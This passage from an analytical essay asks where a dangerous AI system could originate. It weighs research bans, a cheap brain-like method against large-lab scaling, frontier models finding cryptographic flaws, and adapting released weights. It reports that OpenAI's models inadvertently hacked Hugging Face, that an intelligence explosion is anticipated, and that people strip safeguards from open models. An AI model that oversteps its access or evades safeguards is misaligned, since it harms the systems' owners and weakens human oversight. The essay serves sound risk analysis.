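Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It would give governments power over what scientists may study and publish, and an authoritarian state could use the same system to watch its critics. They reply that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more, and that safeguards could limit the authorities' powers. This will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is likely and close. Even the nuclear precedent is legally uncertain. The US government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates free speech.

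Enforcement would be hardest against small experiments. Inspectors can find a data centre by its size and electricity use, but Goodfellow's first GAN ran for minutes and Jordan's tests of Muon took less than half an hour each. MIRI expects to manage this by watching people instead of machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical to frontier development. The group to watch is probably much larger, because the inventors of DPO, QLoRA and Mamba worked at universities and Muon's developers organised themselves online.

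A ban might still work fairly well even if it didn't catch everyone. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and recognition, and a method that nobody can publish or test at scale is worth much less to them. The threat of punishment would also discourage companies from using an illegal discovery. The treaty would be best at preventing the large tests needed before people trust a promising idea, and it would do the least to stop researchers from coming up with one.

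Deciding what to ban would also be difficult. The treaty permits research on specific applications, but the Transformer began as a translation program. Its inventors could truthfully have called their project work on an application, and officials reading the proposal in 2016 would have had little reason to disagree. Rules broad enough to cover the next such project would also stop a lot of harmless work, including methods that reduce the cost and energy use of ordinary AI services. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean losing some benefits and that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within AI.

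Governments have milder options than banning research. Sanderson and colleagues recommend that they learn to monitor and anticipate research on new methods, and perhaps guide it, because limits on hardware would slow progress without ending it. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model with about an eleventh of the GPU-hours for training, on chips weakened to comply with US export controls. A government could also require companies to report large efficiency gains confidentially. This would threaten academic freedom much less than a ban, but it would provide only a warning, and companies might hide their discoveries.

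When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they judged that AI models were not obviously capable of speeding up this research much. They warned that monitoring would become harder if that changed, because inspectors would have to check what existing models were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones. By November 2026, a rented model had produced the main ideas for a new minimum-spanning-tree algorithm. If models can do the same for training methods, inspectors will learn less from interviewing human researchers and will have to read what the models write.

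## What the cases imply about where a dangerous system could originate

None of the five teams built a dangerous system, meaning one that could cause deaths or damage on the scale of a major disaster, or act in ways that people were unable to stop. Stable Diffusion has hurt many people, and GPT-J helped to fill a forum with abuse, but neither came close to being dangerous in this sense. The cases are direct evidence about where methods and abilities came from, so anything they imply about danger is an inference.

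A landmark method, a frontier capability and a dangerous system are three different things. The Transformer was a landmark method, but its first versions were not dangerous. GPT-3 could do things no earlier language model could, and people used it for a year without a catastrophe. A dangerous system might need neither a new method nor frontier performance. For example, a model that was mediocre at most tasks would be dangerous if it were very good at designing viruses.

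There are four main views about where a dangerous system could come from. A small team might build it alone with little compute, or it might appear first at the companies with the most compute. A large company might scale up a small team's idea. Or a small group might modify a model whose weights a large developer had released.

### A small team with little compute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used to describe a small team whose program would run on modest hardware and repeatedly improve itself, going from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the underlying idea in 1964, when he wrote that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". jefftk (2026) quotes the passage in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent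 Machine*.

Most safety researchers no longer expect a dangerous system to come from a small team. Paul Christiano, who has debated Yudkowsky on the subject, pointed out that AI projects now cost billions of dollars and that a takeover by nine people looks even less likely than before.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argued in June 2025 that the old scenario is still broadly right. The cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes believes they all learn in much the same way. The plan for building it has to fit into about 25,000 genes, along with the plan for the rest of the body. People invented farming, science and computers with brains that have hardly changed since they lived on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists, and that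 nobody has discovered how it works. He thinks language models lack it because they get most of their ability by imitating human writing.

Byrnes guesses that a program using this method could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading language model of 2022. He estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new program would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a third of what EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B. He expects the inventors to have something like ten H100s. At 30% of peak speed, these would finish the run in 78 days, and at $2 per GPU-hour it would cost about $37,000. Even MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep ten H100s outside a monitored facility.

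He also expects very little warning. He thinks that after the method's first clearly impressive results, superintelligence would take 0 to 30 more person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. A language model is useful early on because it can repeat what people already know. A program that learned as a brain does would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Language models would do everything better than such a program until it was nearly finished, so hardly anyone would pay attention to it.

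### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that weaker versions of the method would come first and already be worth money. Companies would combine them with language models and run them on their largest clusters. Greenblatt expects somebody with far more hardware to have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple central idea also doesn't guarantee quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing a good model from that core took years.

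Greenblatt used Go to estimate how much more compute a superhuman program needs than a skilled one. He placed a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above, a gap of 5.5. AlphaZero gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in compute, so crossing the gap would take between 10^(5.5/4) ≈ 24 and 10^(5.5/2) ≈ 560 times as much compute. Greenblatt rounds this to between 30 and 300. But he expects slower gains, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, when AI systems reach the level of top human experts. If that rate held across the whole gap, the factor would be 10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000.

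Who could build such a system depends heavily on which factor is right. Starting from Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP, a factor of 30 to 300 means a run costing roughly $1 million to $11 million, which a start-up could raise. A factor of 38,000 means almost 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4 used. The two men's estimates come from different models of how AI will develop, so combining them gives only a rough guide. Still, Byrnes could be right that the discovery would be cheap, even if a large company did the rest of the work.

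Byrnes answered that he had never denied that weak versions would exist, but he thought they would impress nobody. His claim was about the distance from the first impressive results to superintelligence. He also doubted that companies could graft parts of the new method onto language models, because their researchers already know about the brain's other useful tricks. He did not think imitation would help the new method either, because someone who automatically repeated whatever she heard would understand less. He has since compared the situation to spaceflight, where a heat-resistant tile helps a spacecraft but does nothing for an airliner, so people who build airliners have no reason to notice it.

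Greenblatt was not persuaded, since people do learn a lot from each other's example and developers would probably find a way to use that. Another participant argued that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's method must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Somebody else replied that we can infer little from this about the order in which researchers will find those parts. An engineer who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

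Greenblatt made the best objection, using Byrnes's own comparison. Byrnes had likened language models to the Go programs of the early 2010s, and his new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt noted that this implies a world in which language models already do a lot of human work, followed by a year or two of development with enormous computing resources. The history of AlphaGo supports his point about resources, since DeepMind belonged to Google when it built AlphaGo Zero, and by every published estimate that program took far more compute to train than GPT-1 did the following year. So although AlphaGo is a good precedent for a new method quickly overtaking an old one, it is a poor precedent for a small team with few resources doing this.

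### What the record says about Byrnes's scenario

GANs and the Transformer show that a few people can find an important method without much hardware. Neither gave its inventors a system far ahead of everyone else's. Gundlach and colleagues' largest estimate of the Transformer's advantage in 2017 was about 77-fold, but that figure was extrapolated, and the advantage was smaller in small training runs. Byrnes's argument requires a thousandfold gain that already appears in training runs costing less than a car. AlexNet did put a small team ahead, by the equivalent of three to six years of progress on one test, but in 2012 two gaming cards were enough for one of the largest training runs in the field.

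That makes the scenario look unlikely, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. The five cases come from a single decade and a single branch of AI, and Byrnes argues that the next method will belong to a different branch. If such a jump happened once every fifty years on average, a decade without one would be unsurprising.

Early in 2026, Byrnes said that language models had become more capable than he would have guessed. But he still thought they could not do what mathematicians have done over centuries, which is to keep building new ideas on earlier new ideas without anyone supplying fresh examples. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had produced the main ideas for the new minimum-spanning-tree algorithm. This weakens any general doubt about the models' originality, but not his narrower claim, because a single proof does not require years of accumulated learning. In December, Byrnes wrote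 in *My AGI safety research* (2026) that the threat he works on is the same one as in 2019.

He would be wrong about language models if a group of them, cut off from new human writing, kept developing a field of knowledge for the equivalent of many years. He would be wrong about the speed if a brain-like method, once found, improved gradually over several years on large clusters. Greenblatt would have to change his mind if a program that needs little compute suddenly beat the large models at a wide range of tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model of 2025 beat several large models, but only at one kind of puzzle.

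A small team could also lose this race to a large company's models. According to jefftk, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027 because AI is automating more of AI research. If that happens, the models might find Byrnes's method before any person does. Byrnes doubted this in 2025. He also wasn't sure it mattered, since the world would face the same dangerous program either way, but it matters a great deal for deciding whom to watch.

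### The companies with the most compute

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. Mathematicians can rarely prove that no shortcut exists, so they trust a system because skilled people have tried for years to break it and failed. A model that finds a new weakness has therefore done something many experts could not.

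The companies told the US government about the weaknesses but have not named the affected systems, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and are not shared by newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

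This is the best public evidence for the view that dangerous abilities will appear first where there is most compute. The discovery is much closer to a dangerous system than anything in the five cases, though it is not one itself. Anthropic and OpenAI each spend, or are on course to spend, tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. Both found weaknesses within months, which suggests that the ability comes with a certain general level of skill and doesn't depend on one group's clever trick.

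The announcement also followed a series of smaller steps at the same two companies. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that its researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that scrambles data in fewer rounds. Researchers often practise on such versions. Neither attack affected a system in use. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area.

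The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. The incident was limited, and nobody has described it as a catastrophe. But it involved a leading company's models, and no small team has caused a comparable incident with a model it trained itself.

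The statement shows who first reported the weaknesses in public, and they were probably, but not certainly, the first to find them. Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately test their models for cryptographic skill, and they chose to announce what they found. An intelligence agency or a criminal group that discovered the same weaknesses would have kept quiet.

### How long a lead might last

Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography. She welcomes careful disclosure but argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She thinks slowing legitimate research would leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography,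 though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

The two companies agree with her, and their statement may help others a little. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, partly because they knew it was possible. A rival now knows that some deployed cryptography has a flaw that an AI model can find. This is a much weaker clue than OpenAI gave EleutherAI by publishing GPT-3's design, since the rival doesn't know which system to attack or how.

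Falling costs would eventually bring the ability within reach of smaller groups even without any clues. Suppose that it first appears in a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% of peak speed, such a run costs about $935 million. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year and methods become three times as efficient, as MIRI estimates, the cost falls by a factor of 4.5 a year:

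| | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 1.3-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At first | $935 million | $935 million |
| After three years | $10 million | $129 million |
| After five years | $500,000 | $34 million |

The slower rate is the 2026 forum post's estimate for core learning methods. Both columns exclude experiments and salaries. A group like EleutherAI with a generous sponsor could repeat the run in five years if the left-hand column is right, but not if the right-hand column is.

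A small team also doesn't have to wait if it can rent the model. Khanna and his two co-authors did their work with a model that OpenAI sells to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. For now, a small team's access to this ability depends on how well those safeguards work.

Among the older cases, GPT-3 supports the idea that advances come first from the groups with the most compute, since EleutherAI could not match it even though it knew the design. But the five cases were chosen because small teams succeeded, so we cannot use them to estimate how often large companies got there first. One of them, AlexNet, also counts against the idea, because its makers won without needing a company's cluster. The idea would be less plausible if a group with a small fraction of the leaders' compute demonstrated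 a dangerous ability before they did. For instance, it would be a good test if a university group announced that it had found the same cryptographic weaknesses earlier with its own model.

### A small team's idea and a large company's computers

The five histories best fit the view that a dangerous system would originate with whoever enlarges a method, rather than with its inventors. OpenAI enlarged the Transformer into GPT-3, and Stability AI paid to enlarge latent diffusion. More recently, Moonshot took Keller Jordan's Muon from tiny tests to a very large training run. In each case the method was harmless at the size its inventors could afford, and whoever enlarged it was the first to see much of what it could do.

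New approaches used to take years to scale up, which gave everyone some time to react. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that developers spent most of those years scaling up, which they have now done. If somebody found a new approach in 2030, he says, a leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute for a model the size of a human brain. The arithmetic supports this, since a cluster that could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days could repeat all of GPT-3's training in about an hour and a half.

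A team needs more than chips to scale up a method. EleutherAI needed two weeks just to get the network between its 12 servers working properly, and a very unfamiliar method might run badly on hardware that manufacturers have optimised for Transformers. Even so, a team could now go from a promising small result to a very large version in months.

Alexander also estimates how soon a new approach might arrive, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which says that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Nine years have passed since the Transformer. In one common form of the rule, the chance that it will still be the latest advance of its kind after t more years is

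9 / (9 + t)

By this rule, the chance of a successor is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years. He expects the real wait to be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI can increasingly help them. The rule uses almost no information, and a different choice of landmarks would change the answer. Still, it shows that needing a new idea is not a reason to assume that danger is decades away.

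The main weakness of this account is that large companies can overlook good ideas. Google employed the people who invented the Transformer but passed over Noam Shazeer's proposal to train a huge one. Alexander expects the leading laboratories to avoid risky new approaches as long as making language models larger keeps improving them, and then to try the approaches they already have. Until then, a less wealthy company might take the risk, as OpenAI did when it was much smaller than Google. So the company that scales up an idea needs a great deal of money, but it need not be the richest.

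The companies may also stop needing other people's ideas. OpenAI developed the first reasoning model itself, and Barnett counted only seven of the 36 methods he listed as academic. If AI models take over much of the research, they will do most of it where the chips are, and small teams' contributions could become minor.

The close fit with history comes partly from how the cases are chosen. A method counts as a landmark because others adopted it, and adoption usually involves making it bigger. The list therefore omits any method that stayed small, including any its inventors decided was too risky to publish. Leahy held back his copy of GPT-2 for a similar reason, and people know about it only because he said so.

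A system that was already dangerous at the size its inventors could afford would refute this account and support Byrnes. A dangerous system whose important methods all came from a company's large research programme, with no small group behind any of them, would also count against the account. Outsiders might never find out where the methods came from, because companies no longer publish enough to trace them.

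### Released weights in other hands

If somebody publishes the weights of a capable model, a small group can adapt it without a new idea or a computing cluster. The paper s1 fine-tuned one of Alibaba's models for about $14. A single person made GPT-4chan in the same way, and abusers adapted Stable Diffusion for purposes its developers had prohibited. Of the four routes, individuals and small groups have most clearly caused harm through this one.

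Fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities that a model already has and adds few new ones. For example, s1 beat o1-preview at contest mathematics but not at advanced science. How dangerous an altered model could be therefore depends mainly on what the large developer chose to release, and a developer can test its model first and keep it private if the results are bad. OpenAI's limits on Astra are a cautious version of this approach, and they work because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers.

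Other developers don't have to be as cautious, however, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that some of them are outside the United States. If any developer released an open-weight model with the same cryptographic skill before mid-2027, the two companies could still be replacing their own systems, and many organisations will take longer. Stealing a private model's weights could have the same effect, and both companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

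EleutherAI defended releasing a model like GPT-3 partly because people had used the original for a year without a catastrophe. That argument was reasonable for GPT-3, but it is a poor one for a model whose owner blocks its most dangerous uses. A year without a catastrophe may only show that the blocks worked, and people who download a model's weights can remove those blocks.

Removing dangerous material before training is more promising, as EleutherAI's 2025 test with text on biological weapons suggested, but it would probably be harder for cryptography. Knowledge about particular viruses is contained in a fairly distinct body of text, whereas finding new flaws in a cipher takes general mathematical skill, and few developers would want to sell a model without that.

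GPT-J and Stable Diffusion show that people will remove safeguards from an open model within days or weeks, and that its developer cannot take the weights back. They leave open how dangerous a modified model could be, because both were too weak to do mass harm however they were changed. The risk would be much less worrying if the safeguards on a highly capable open model withstood skilled, well-funded attempts to remove them.

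A record without disasters would be less reassuring. Suppose open models with abilities that testers considered dangerous had been available for three years without a disaster. Even if disasters happened at random and averaged one a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Ruling out an average of one disaster a decade with the same confidence would take 30 years without one.
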